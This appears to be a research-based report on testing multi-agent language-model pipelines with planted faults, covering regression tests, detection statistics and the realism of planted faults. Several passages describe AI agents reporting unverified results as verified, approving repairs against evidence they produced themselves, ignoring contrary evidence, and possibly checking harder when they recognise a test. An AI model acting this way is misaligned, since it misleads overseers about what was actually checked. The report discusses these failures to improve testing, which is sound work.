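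The gap is large mainly because of where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault conditions affected the worker's handoff of evidence, but the flat workflow also had a direct route that carried an intact copy. When the handoff was missing, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. When the fault occurred before the worker sent its evidence down both routes, the difference was under one point. The scoring may also widen the gap, because some tasks count a right answer without its evidence as a failure. The result suggests that an unaffected route to the evidence is valuable, not that flat workflows are better in general.

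To compare changing the workflow with changing the model, Zhou and colleagues matched 1,408 faulted cases across all three workflows and all three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B). Switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed cases, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. A better model can't help if the only message with the required evidence never arrives. The choice of model mattered more in the flat workflow, where the evidence was still available. Among tasks that succeeded in the clean run, the fault ruined 37% to 62% in the flat workflow, depending on the model, and about 96% to 97% in the other two.

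In the website administration tasks, an agent that lost a tool result could sometimes recover without a second copy by looking at the page again. With DeepSeek V4 Flash in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 of the 110 runs that lost a tool result later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

A second check helps only if the same fault does not affect it too. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues corrupted or removed part of the evidence in 18 sequential runs, all of which failed. A protection scheme that checked the evidence and fetched it again rescued all 18, but it rescued none when the same fault also affected the newly fetched evidence.

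Faults that leave a message readable are the hardest to notice. Zhou and colleagues call a failure *silent* if the run doesn't immediately reject the message or stop, but fails later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing and 26.3% when the content was wrong. It was zero when the evidence arrived too late or not at all, because a missing message tends to halt the work.

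The flat workflow barely reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of its runs compared with 17.6% in the sequential workflow. They made up about half of the flat workflow's remaining failures. In the software repair tasks, every flat run with partly missing evidence failed, although a complete copy had also been sent directly. The scoring rule may explain some of this, but sending a stage a good copy alongside a bad one doesn't ensure that it will compare them.

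### What a stronger model adds

When agents can check the source, the choice of model clearly affects whether they catch an error. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents questions about small data tables and changed what a tool returned, but not the underlying data. In one example, the tool reports the right revenue figure for the wrong store, and the agent can find the mistake by reading the rows. The table compares two of their models on 34 numerical tasks in three agent frameworks.

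| Framework | GPT-5.4-mini, correct with the fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 32% | 68% |
| smolagents | 62% | 85% |
| AutoGen | 53% | 82% |

In LangGraph, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the wrong result without checking it in 79% of the runs with the fault, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models had the same access, but Claude used it more often. Their ability to do the ordinary task doesn't explain the difference, since both scored at least 97% in every framework without the fault.

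Tao and Yin also found that when an agent improves after being asked to verify its answer, the improvement can come from the second attempt rather than the checking. If the tool returns a wrong value only once, an agent that starts again will read good data even without being told to check. When the tool kept returning wrong values, agents often checked and adopted a wrong answer anyway. A team that adds a checking stage should therefore compare it with a second attempt that has no checking instruction.

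A stronger model may still check work against the wrong evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced GPT-5.6-luna with the stronger GPT-5.6-terra in a system that verifies agents' work. The stronger model corrected some errors in finding evidence. But both models approved an agent's database repair by checking it against the database the agent had repaired, which can't show that the repair was right. In the release review, B would make the same mistake if it checked A's rating against a summary that A had written.

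Capable models can sometimes do well without the source, as the best of the judges in *The Hallucination Snowball* did, so Bu and colleagues' experiment is not enough to conclude that the model hardly matters. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, and it ran with reasoning off, which gave it less opportunity to work through an inconsistency. None of the experiments here tests the strongest models of late 2026 as later stages with and without the source. A company could run that comparison on the release review by testing its current model and a stronger one in role B, each with and without the files, then repeating all four set-ups with a second reviewer.

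### If a stage can redo the work, why keep the pipeline?

One objection to giving B the source files is that B could then review the code itself, so the company could remove A and let B do the whole job. Bu and colleagues' results support this objection for arithmetic. They call their repair "the single call in disguise", and they compared the fault-free pipeline with a single model call that answered the problem directly.

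| Model | Pipeline, only the first stage has the problem | Pipeline, all stages have it | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

The single call beat the original pipeline on three of the four models, and on Phi-4 the difference could be chance. With access at every stage, the pipeline did about as well as the single call on three models but still did worse on Llama. The three-stage version did about as well as the single call on all four. None of these pipelines reliably beat the single call, so a team with short, self-contained problems like these has little reason to build a pipeline.

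There is also a theoretical case for the single call. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything one model could see, and $M$ a message written from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can omit information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

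Real models are not ideal readers, and they tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this cost against the cost of losing information in a handoff. Let $g(c)$ be the negative logarithm of the chance that a step succeeds when the model has $c$ tokens in view. If the steps are independent and all have to succeed, splitting $L$ steps among $n$ agents is better when

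$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_t) \;>\; \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c'_t) + (n-1)\,h.$$

Here $c_t$ is the text a single agent has accumulated by step $t$, $c'_t$ is the smaller amount a fresh agent has in view, and $h$ is the loss at each handoff. Their example is a ledger with one transaction per step. With the values they assume, one agent gets a 20-transaction ledger entirely right 57% of the time, and a chain of agents that handle five transactions each does so 71% of the time. At 50 transactions, the figures are 6% and 41%.

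Anchan and Sen then measured both costs on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting the work would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the only lengths they compared. The single agent might have been better below 20. These findings come from one task and one model, but they show why a result from short arithmetic problems may not carry over to long tasks.

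A pipeline can also add information that a single reading of the input can't provide. If B runs the refund tests, their result is new evidence, so the inequality above doesn't apply to it. A company may also use a pipeline for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It may not want the model that reads untrusted code to be able to release software, or it may need a separate approval on record.

With access to the source, B can check A's work without repeating all of it. To check a severity rating, B can open the one file that the rating concerns. That would catch the wrong rating of the double refund with a fraction of the reading that A did, but it would miss a defect that A left off the list.

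Source access is often more complicated outside arithmetic. Each of Bu and colleagues' arithmetic problems contains everything needed to reach one correct answer, so a stage that has the problem can solve it again. File 23 shows that the software can pay a refund twice, but whether that should block a release may also depend on payment volumes, company policy and how quickly someone could reverse the payments. If the files don't record those facts, giving B the files is not enough. Bu and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, research across many documents, or other work without a checkable answer.

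## How do these tests become end-to-end regression tests?

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The company can turn any chain-level test into one by saving the fault, running it against the old and new versions of the pipeline, and comparing the results. It has to test the unchanged stages too, because a change to one stage can stop another from catching faults.

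Suppose the company rewrites A's prompt to make its reports shorter. A still finds every defect and rates it correctly, so its component score stays the same. But the old reports described each defect, and B caught wrong ratings by comparing them with the descriptions. For example, "pays the same refund twice" didn't fit a rating of "minor". The new reports give only a file name and a rating, so B can no longer catch wrong ratings this way, even though B itself hasn't changed.

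*AgentEval* (2026), which scores each step of a workflow separately, describes a real case in which a team replaced a structured instruction in an agent's prompt with free-form text. The account-lookup step got worse, as did later steps, and the team reversed the change within hours. Some alarms were less clear. Of the 23 regressions that the system flagged during its pilot, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false alarms.

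A new model can have the same effect. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 wrapped some outputs in extra metadata, which could break a later stage that expects a field in a fixed place. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a frontier model slightly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse. Engineers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) add that a provider can update a model, so a pipeline can regress even when the team hasn't changed its code or prompts.

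### What to run again

A change can affect the stage it touches and every stage after it. If a later stage can send work back, the earlier stages have to run again too.

| Change | Stages to run again | A's saved reports |
|---|---|---|
| B's prompt or model | B, C and D | Still usable |
| A's prompt or model | All four | Replace them and plant the faults again |
| A tool that A and B share | All four | Replace them if the tool's results have changed |
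| The format of A's report | All four | Convert or replace them |
| The judge that scores the outputs | None; score both versions' saved outputs again | Still usable |

To reuse saved work safely, the company needs to know which later results depended on the step that changed. Jarmak recommends recording these dependencies in the log and giving each replay its own label. Without the label, a log can mix steps from incompatible runs and still look consistent.

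The test program may also need repairs. *MuninAI* advises inspecting anything that interprets a model's output, such as the answer scorer, before trusting the first score from a new model. Its own testing exposed three defects, one of them in the test program.

### Three ways to run the test

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole chain live and plant the fault in A's new report | Highest, because A reads 40 files in every run | Small changes in B, C or D, which variation in A's reports can hide |
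| Save one faulty report from A and give it to live B, C and D | Lower, because A doesn't run | Problems caused by a change in A's reports |
| Check saved traces (records of each stage's inputs, actions and outputs) | Almost nothing | How any changed stage would respond |

Saved traces are useful for trying out a new judge or finding past runs in which C dropped a warning, but a changed stage has no traces until it runs.

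In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) compared replaying every step with running some steps live. Their software records each model call, tool call and routing decision, and lets a developer choose which steps to rerun with new code. In one of the six small incidents they built, an agent receives a request for a trade of about $1,000 but sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repaired trading tool blocks the sale. A test that replayed the first model call and ran the trading tool live failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. A test that replayed every step failed on both, because it returned the recorded sale without running either version.

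Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests with live steps caught 51 of them, and the full replays caught none. Of the 141 changes that the live tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the other 31 altered only details that the tests were designed to ignore. Full replays would also miss changes to any other kind of stage, because they never run the changed part. The 51 catches are weaker evidence about language models, since the model calls were simulated and the changes were all in ordinary code.

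Live stages may also call tools, and recorded tool results have limits. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, points out that if a test returns recorded results in a fixed order, a stage that makes the same two requests in the opposite order gets the wrong answers. Song instead matches each result to its request. But a recording has no result for a request that the old version never made. If the new B opens file 24 and the old B never did, the test needs the file itself. In the release review, the company can save all 40 files.

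*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the old tool results and measuring how often it reaches the old verdict. This measures change rather than quality, so the score would fall if a new B caught a fault that the old B missed.

### Assertions that allow for different wording

An assertion is a condition that a program or judge checks after a run. Since stages word their reports differently each time, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that assertions must allow legitimate variation and still be precise enough to catch real failures. Three assertions suit most planted faults:

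- A later stage flags the fault, in any words that dispute the specific claim.
- No later stage states a conclusion that depends on the fault. In the release review, C must not write that there are no blocking defects.
- The evidence cited for the flag exists. If B cites lines 40 to 52 of file 23, a program can confirm that the file has those lines.

The lines could exist and have nothing to do with refunds, so the program should also check that they belong to the refund code.

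Song suggests a handoff format that lists verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in separate fields. With this format, a test can also check that no stage moves a claim from the hypotheses to the facts without citing new evidence.

A test can give the wrong result if it requires later runs to match the sequence of actions saved from a good run. A new B might open the payment policy before file 23 instead of after it and still correct the rating, yet fail the test. Another B might open both in the saved order and pass, even though it confirmed the wrong rating. When order matters, as when the refund tests have to run after the last code change, the tester can check only that condition.

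### Has detection fallen?

Suppose the old version detects 80% of planted faults, and the company wants to notice if the new version detects only 70%. This takes more runs than estimating a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of independent runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 290.$$

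The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives it 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With only 60 runs per version, the company would miss the fall about three times in four.

Pairing reduces the number of runs. If both versions face the same faults, only the cases with different results show a change. Let $q$ be the share of such cases and $d$ the fall in the detection rate. The number of pairs is then about

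$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

If the two versions' results are unrelated, $q$ is 38% and $n$ is again about 290. If $q$ is 20%, about 149 pairs are enough, and if it is 14%, about 102. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this reduction on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing cut the number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Two versions of one pipeline might agree more closely than two different models, but random variation between runs limits the reduction.

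Scoring each stage can also reduce the number of test cases needed. In simulated updates, *AgentEval* needed a quarter as many cases as a test that scored only the final result.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates within model families can raise the average score while making some cases worse. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, consistently predicted which answers would get worse, so a team can't safely rerun only the cases that look risky. *CASPER* (2026) judges regressions on groups of related cases, because a single case is too fine a measure and an overall score is too coarse. The company could treat wrong ratings and lost caveats as separate groups, but each group would need enough cases for its own comparison.

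### AgentAssay's verdicts and savings

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, sets out a decision rule for comparing two versions of an agent. The company chooses a significance level, the power it wants, and the smallest fall that matters, $\delta$. The rule then gives one of three verdicts:

- *Fail* if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least $\delta$.
- *Pass* if there is no significant fall and the test had enough power to find one.
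- *Inconclusive* in all other cases, which go to a person for review.

The inconclusive verdict is useful because a test with too few runs could otherwise look like a pass. But the rule for failing can't catch a fall of $\delta$ with the chosen power, although Bhardwaj claims it does. If $\delta$ is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10, the observed fall will be smaller than 10 about half the time, however many runs the company makes, and the rule then won't return "fail". To catch a 10-point fall reliably, the company would have to set $\delta$ well below 10.

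*AgentAssay* also uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. After each run, a program updates a score that compares two explanations of the results, a healthy agent with success rate $\theta$ and a regressed one with rate $\theta-\delta$:

$$\Lambda_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(r_i\mid\theta-\delta)}{P(r_i\mid\theta)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of run $i$. For example, $\theta$ could be 90% and $\delta$ 10 points, with a 5% chance of failing a healthy agent and a 10% chance of passing a regressed one. Each success then lowers the score by 0.12, and each failure raises it by 0.69. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, although the report's worked example gives 52 and 34, respectively. A fixed-size test would need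 about 100. Both tests compare one agent with a fixed threshold, so measuring the old version's rate takes additional runs.

Bhardwaj claims savings of 78% to 100%, based on 7,605 short runs across five models, at a total cost of $227. The 78% comes from the sequential test stopping after 22 runs instead of 100. But every agent in that experiment had a 100% pass rate, so the test always stopped at the same early point. Agents closer to the threshold would need more runs. The 100% comes from reading saved traces instead of running the agent, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that regression testing still requires live runs of the new version.

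*AgentAssay* also reduces each run to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, and tests whether these numbers shift. The report gives this method 86% power in one place and 79% in another. No agent's pass rate fell, so these figures show that the method can detect some change in behaviour, not a loss of quality. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with regressions introduced on purpose. A fingerprint could still be a useful warning if, for example, B stopped opening files. *AgentAssay* is a single-author technical report that offers good reasons to use three verdicts and early stopping, but little evidence for the size of the savings it claims.

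### A complete test for the release review

Suppose the company wants to move B, which can now open the source files, to a new model. The test below checks whether the pipeline still catches wrong severity ratings.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Fixture | 150 versions of the shop software, each with one serious defect and several minor ones. For each version, the company saves the 40 source files and a report from A that a person has checked. |
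| Planted fault | In a copy of A's report, the serious defect's rating changes from "blocking" to "minor". Everything else stays the same. |
| Clean twin | The original report and the same files. |
| Release control | The same software with the serious defect repaired, and a correct report. |
| Assertions for the faulted run | B disputes the rating; the lines B cites exist and belong to the defective code; C reports a blocking or disputed defect; D holds the release. |
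| Assertions for the other runs | No stage disputes a correct rating; D holds the clean twin and releases the control. |
| Number of runs | 150 cases × 3 inputs × 2 versions = 900 runs of B, C and D, plus 20 live runs of the whole chain with the new B. |

The pipeline catches a fault only if all four assertions for the faulted run hold. The company also records each assertion separately to see which stage failed. The paired formula gives 150 cases, assuming the two versions differ on 20% of them. The release control guards against a D that holds every release.

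Both versions should run over the same few days, in mixed order. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. That may have been a silent change by the provider or random variation. Either could distort a comparison with old results.

For the pass rule, let $l$ be the number of faults that only the old version caught, $g$ the number that only the new version caught, and $N$ the number of cases. The change in the catch rate and its approximate 95% interval are

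$$\frac{g-l}{N}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{N}}.$$

The new version passes if the whole interval is above −10 points. It fails if the whole interval is below zero and at least part of it is at or below −10. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Caught only by the old version | Caught only by the new version | Change, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −2.7 | −7.9 to +2.5 | Pass |
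| 15 | 7 | −5.3 | −11.4 to +0.7 | Inconclusive |
| 18 | 6 | −8.0 | −14.3 to −1.7 | Fail |

The company applies the same margin to false alarms on the clean twins and wrong decisions on the release controls, and the new version must pass all three comparisons. The extra comparisons can delay a good version without making a bad one more likely to pass. If a result is inconclusive, the company can add a second set of cases prepared in advance, though checking the results twice slightly raises the chance of a wrong verdict.

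The 20 live runs check that the new B can work with fresh reports from A. They are too few to measure the failure rate, since even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

Song proposes a stricter rule for safety requirements, that every case must succeed in every one of several runs. This suits a requirement that ordinary code enforces, such as one that a release tool must not act while a blocking defect is open. It is too strict for detection by a language model. If B caught each of 20 faults 99% of the time, it would have only a 37% chance of catching all 20 in every one of five runs.

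### Keeping the fault set useful

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* similarly recommends running failure tests, including tests of corrupted handoffs, on every change in behaviour and blocking releases that perform worse on them. It also advises teams to add scenarios from production incidents and review the set every quarter.

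Suppose B confirms a wrong rating in real use, and the company releases the double refund. To turn this into a test, the company saves A's report and the files as they were at the time, removes any personal data, and records the right decision. It should then run the test several times before repairing the pipeline. If the unrepaired pipeline passes every time, the test hasn't reproduced the incident.

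As the set grows, running all of it on every change becomes expensive. Song recommends running 5% to 15% of the cases on each change, including every safety case, past incidents and any cases related to the change. The full set runs less often. Song advises against using a cheaper model for the frequent tests, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

Some cases should stay hidden from the developers. If they can see that the test uses double refunds, they might add "double refunds are always blocking" to B's prompt. B would then pass the test and still miss a double charge. When a developer inspects a hidden case to find a problem, Song moves that case to the open set and adds a new hidden case. Developers have already seen the incidents they repair, so the company should hide variants instead, such as a double charge in a different file.

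A case becomes stale when a change in company policy changes the right answer, the feature no longer exists, or no stage uses the old handoff format. If only the format has changed, the company can generate a new report and plant the fault again. Song allows teams to retire stale cases after a review, but never to drop a failing case just to get a release through. After any change to the set, both versions have to run on the updated set, or a difference in scores might come from the change in cases.

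Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when an agent's test set is good enough. One practical way to check a test set is to break the pipeline on purpose. Bhardwaj lists removing an instruction from a prompt as one such change. The company could delete B's instruction to check severity ratings and run the regression test. If the test still passes, either B didn't need the instruction or the test can't detect its loss.

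## Do planted faults stand for the faults that occur in use?

A pipeline can catch every planted fault and still miss faults that occur in ordinary use. Planted faults may be easier to notice, differ in kind, or enter the pipeline at a different point. The regression test for the release review changes a rating from "blocking" to "minor" in 150 reports. If A rarely gets a rating wrong but often overlooks a defect, a perfect score on that test is weak evidence that the pipeline will prevent bad releases.

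Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) measured how much a fault's obviousness matters by planting faults in the tools of agents based on six models. Over 1,920 trials, the agents treated the fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. In 26.8% of trials they also reported problems that did not exist, so some of the 58.8% may be luck. Mazumder and Lia also found that results depended heavily on the kind of fault, so the choice of kinds can largely determine a test's overall score.

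### How agents fail without a planted fault

To judge whether planted faults are realistic, a tester needs a record of *natural faults*, which nobody planted. Wang and colleagues compiled such a record from 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, its cause, any evidence against it and any response to it.

In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was 67% of the run. This supports planting faults in an early stage. However, the kinds of fault in these runs match the release review less closely.

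| Origin of the natural fault | Runs | Closest planted fault in the release review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | None |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 25 | Fabricated source; false report of checking |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | Wrong value; missing item; lost qualification |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 | Altered or misdirected handoff |
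| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | Changed tool result |
| Defective task description | 4 | Changed instructions |
| Fault in an external system | 1 | Stale data |

Changing a word in a handoff does not imitate a wrong decision well. For example, if A decides to review only the files that changed since the last release, every line of its report may be correct even though the plan is faulty.

In most of the runs, no agent acted on the available evidence against the error. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Contradicting the surrounding text therefore does not by itself make a planted fault unrealistic.

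An agent or tool flagged a problem in about a third of the runs, but no response removed the error completely. This is nearly true by definition, because a fault that the agents had fully repaired could not have led to the failure and so would not have been recorded. In 11 runs, the recorded fault came after the step that human annotators had blamed. In most of those runs, the blamed step was a real error that the agents later repaired.

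The annotators were also AI models. Wang and colleagues gave each run to a separate instance of Claude, which read the whole run and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. A program checked the format of the answers, but nobody has measured how often people would agree with them. The closest check is a comparison, in 88 runs, with human labels that the annotators did not use. Claude and the human labellers placed the fault within one step of each other 59% of the time, although they were answering slightly different questions. The findings about early onset and unused evidence are therefore plausible, but the exact shares in the table are less certain. Wang and colleagues expect a human check to change some of the fault kinds that Claude assigned.

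### MAST, Who&When and newer records

The human labels came from Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Each label identifies the agent responsible and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. According to Wang and colleagues, the best automated method in the original study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

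Some of the labels also miss the real cause. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the dataset ended when a model provider's content filter blocked a call. In 25 of them, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25, the label attributes the failure to an agent that did not make the blocked call. Few testers would think to plant such a fault, which is one reason to study real records first.

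The other seven runs came from the dataset behind MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Huo and colleagues describe MAST as 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 runs. Three human annotators agreed well on the modes (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure comes from 15 runs, and a language model labelled the full dataset.

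MAST's modes describe symptoms, so a tester can't determine from them which faults to plant. Wang and colleagues assigned the mode "incorrect verification" to 44 runs and found five origins: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. A test set with one fault per mode could leave out most of these origins.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents a newer dataset, TRAVERSE, of 2,518 runs, with the first mistake in each faulty run marked by human annotators. The researchers never observed one of the categories they had defined in advance, a missed change in the state of the environment. A tester who invents faults to plant could likewise use runs on a kind that rarely occurs. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in under a third of the runs, which is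 another reason to have people check Wang and colleagues' annotations.

Collections of failures also leave out faults that nobody noticed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that taxonomies such as MAST do not cover failures without a crash, an error message or a failed task. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* describes a run that broke the system's rules for reaching a decision but still counted as a success, so an analysis of failures would never have included it. The company would have the same problem if it collected faults only from releases that customers complained about.

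### The same models on planted and natural faults

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, compared planted and natural faults directly. Their agents had to identify which object in a database had caused a wrong figure. The planted faults included renamed columns and duplicated records. The natural ones were real users' faulty queries, which the researchers placed in otherwise clean databases.

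| Model | Correct on planted faults | Correct on natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

Scores on planted faults ranked the models in the same order as scores on natural faults, as they did in an earlier comparison of three older models. But the planted-fault scores were far too low for the best model and too high for the other two, so no single correction factor would convert one set of scores into the other. The two sets of faults probably differ in more than their origin. In every natural case, the fault was in the report that contained the user's query, so a model that tends to blame the report would score very well, and one that tends to search further upstream would score close to zero. The natural set was also small, with about 40 cases per model.

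Models also do much better on planted errors than on real ones in ordinary prose. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models can find wrong words in a text. On planted errors, the best F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right) was 52%. On 147 errors from published corrections, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 16.9%. The study suggests that finding the real errors depended more on background knowledge.

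Even which of two methods scores higher can depend on whether the errors are planted or natural. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied AFTraj, a benchmark in which a method must name the turn where a run first went wrong. GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that read each turn separately both got 50.3% right overall. The classifier led 65.7% to 48.1% on planted errors, while GPT-4.1 led 54.5% to 20.0% on natural ones. The type of task may explain part of this difference, since every coding failure in the test set was planted and most failures in tasks with tools were natural. On the tool tasks alone, the classifier scored 12.5 points higher on planted errors than on natural ones, down from 45.7 points across all tasks, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

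### What mutation testing found

Software engineers face the same question with mutation testing, which judges a test suite by the small planted bugs it catches. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises the earlier comparisons. The first found that planted and real bugs caused quite similar errors, and a later one concluded that carefully selected planted bugs give a good indication of how well a suite detects real ones. But a study of the order in which to run tests found that planted bugs may be a poor substitute for real ones. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still accepts planted bugs in many settings, but warns that they may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few algorithmic ones.

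Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so real bugs are small deviations from correct code. It also assumes the *coupling effect*, described in *Mutation Analysis* (2022), in which tests that detect simple faults are highly likely to detect complex ones too.

Neither assumption carries over safely to pipelines of language models. A wrong plan is not a small deviation from a right one. And even if B detects that "minor" doesn't fit the description of a double refund, there is little reason to expect it to detect a missing file. Natural faults can also combine. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. When *VERSE* (2026) planted two faults at once in runs that had succeeded, 81.0% of the runs failed, more than with either fault alone. A test with one fault per run could therefore underestimate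 the damage.

The results of a program's tests depend only on what the code does, so the style of a planted bug can't affect them. A language model processes the text of the fault itself and may detect odd wording. Its results also vary more. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs without a fault agreed only 63.3% of the time.

Planted faults carry over best to comparing two versions of a pipeline, since they may rank the versions correctly even when the rates are wrong. The advice to match the fault to the purpose also applies. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by a language model with faults produced by fixed rules in OpenStack, a cloud-computing system. It notes that stopping a service at once tests something different from introducing a small defect that lets a wrong state spread. A chain-level test needs mostly small defects of this kind.

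### Recognising the test

A stage that recognises a test may check more carefully than it does in ordinary work, so the test would overstate its detection rate. Planted faults can carry giveaways. Xu and Gao examined two agent systems in Who&When Pro, which succeeds Who&When and contains planted errors. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the step with the planted error in 95% of runs from one system and 100% from the other. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the wording contained traces of the planting or the agent had stated its mistake plainly.

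One clearly artificial giveaway was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs from one system. Models without special training did not seem to rely on it. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, none of the 361 correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to the new stopping point.

The models' task in these experiments was to find an error, so the results don't show whether a stage checks more thoroughly when its input looks like a test. The company can check this by comparing B's behaviour on clean test runs and on real releases of similar size. If B opens 12 files on average in the test and five in ordinary use, its detection rate is probably higher in the test than in use. The tester should also remove obvious clues, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* does by deleting fault markers from the record before anyone diagnoses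 it.

### Tuning to known faults

Xu and Gao also trained two small open models on labeled runs in which the reasoning stopped. The trained models found the planted error at least 99.7% of the time, about 41 points more often than GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before training, the same change lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. The trained models had learned to locate where the reasoning stopped, which was not apparent from their near-perfect scores.

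Developers who revise B's prompt until it passes a fixed set of faults could make a similar mistake, although this experiment changed the models, not their prompts. Hidden cases only partly protect against this. If the same procedure produced the hidden and open faults, both sets will contain the same telltale patterns, so the hidden set should include natural faults.

Training on planted faults can still teach something useful. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on renamed columns and other faults in one data pipeline, then tested it on renamed columns in two pipelines not used in training. Its accuracy rose from 85% to 100% in one and from 95% to 99% in the other. But the model had trained on this type of fault, and the researchers did not test it on natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), however, training did not teach the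 model to correct itself even though the planted errors covered nearly all the kinds it made on its own, so matching the content of natural errors may not be enough.

### Checking and revising the fault set

The company can start by having a person compare A's reports with the source files in a random sample of ordinary releases, including successful ones. It then saves each faulty report with its source files. Some natural faults will be hard to reproduce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt that reproduced only 52% of the faults in existing collections. The company should also record the faults it can't reproduce, or its set of natural faults will over-represent those that are easy to reproduce.

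The company then sorts planted and natural faults by cause and by where they entered. To compare their plausibility, it can mix equal numbers of both and have people and a simple word-based classifier try to pick out the planted ones. If either does much better than chance, the planted faults need rewriting. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a similar check, and also requires that each planted fault match a documented failure and that people confirm a sample. The verdict on realism for one of its own two sets of faults was "undetermined".

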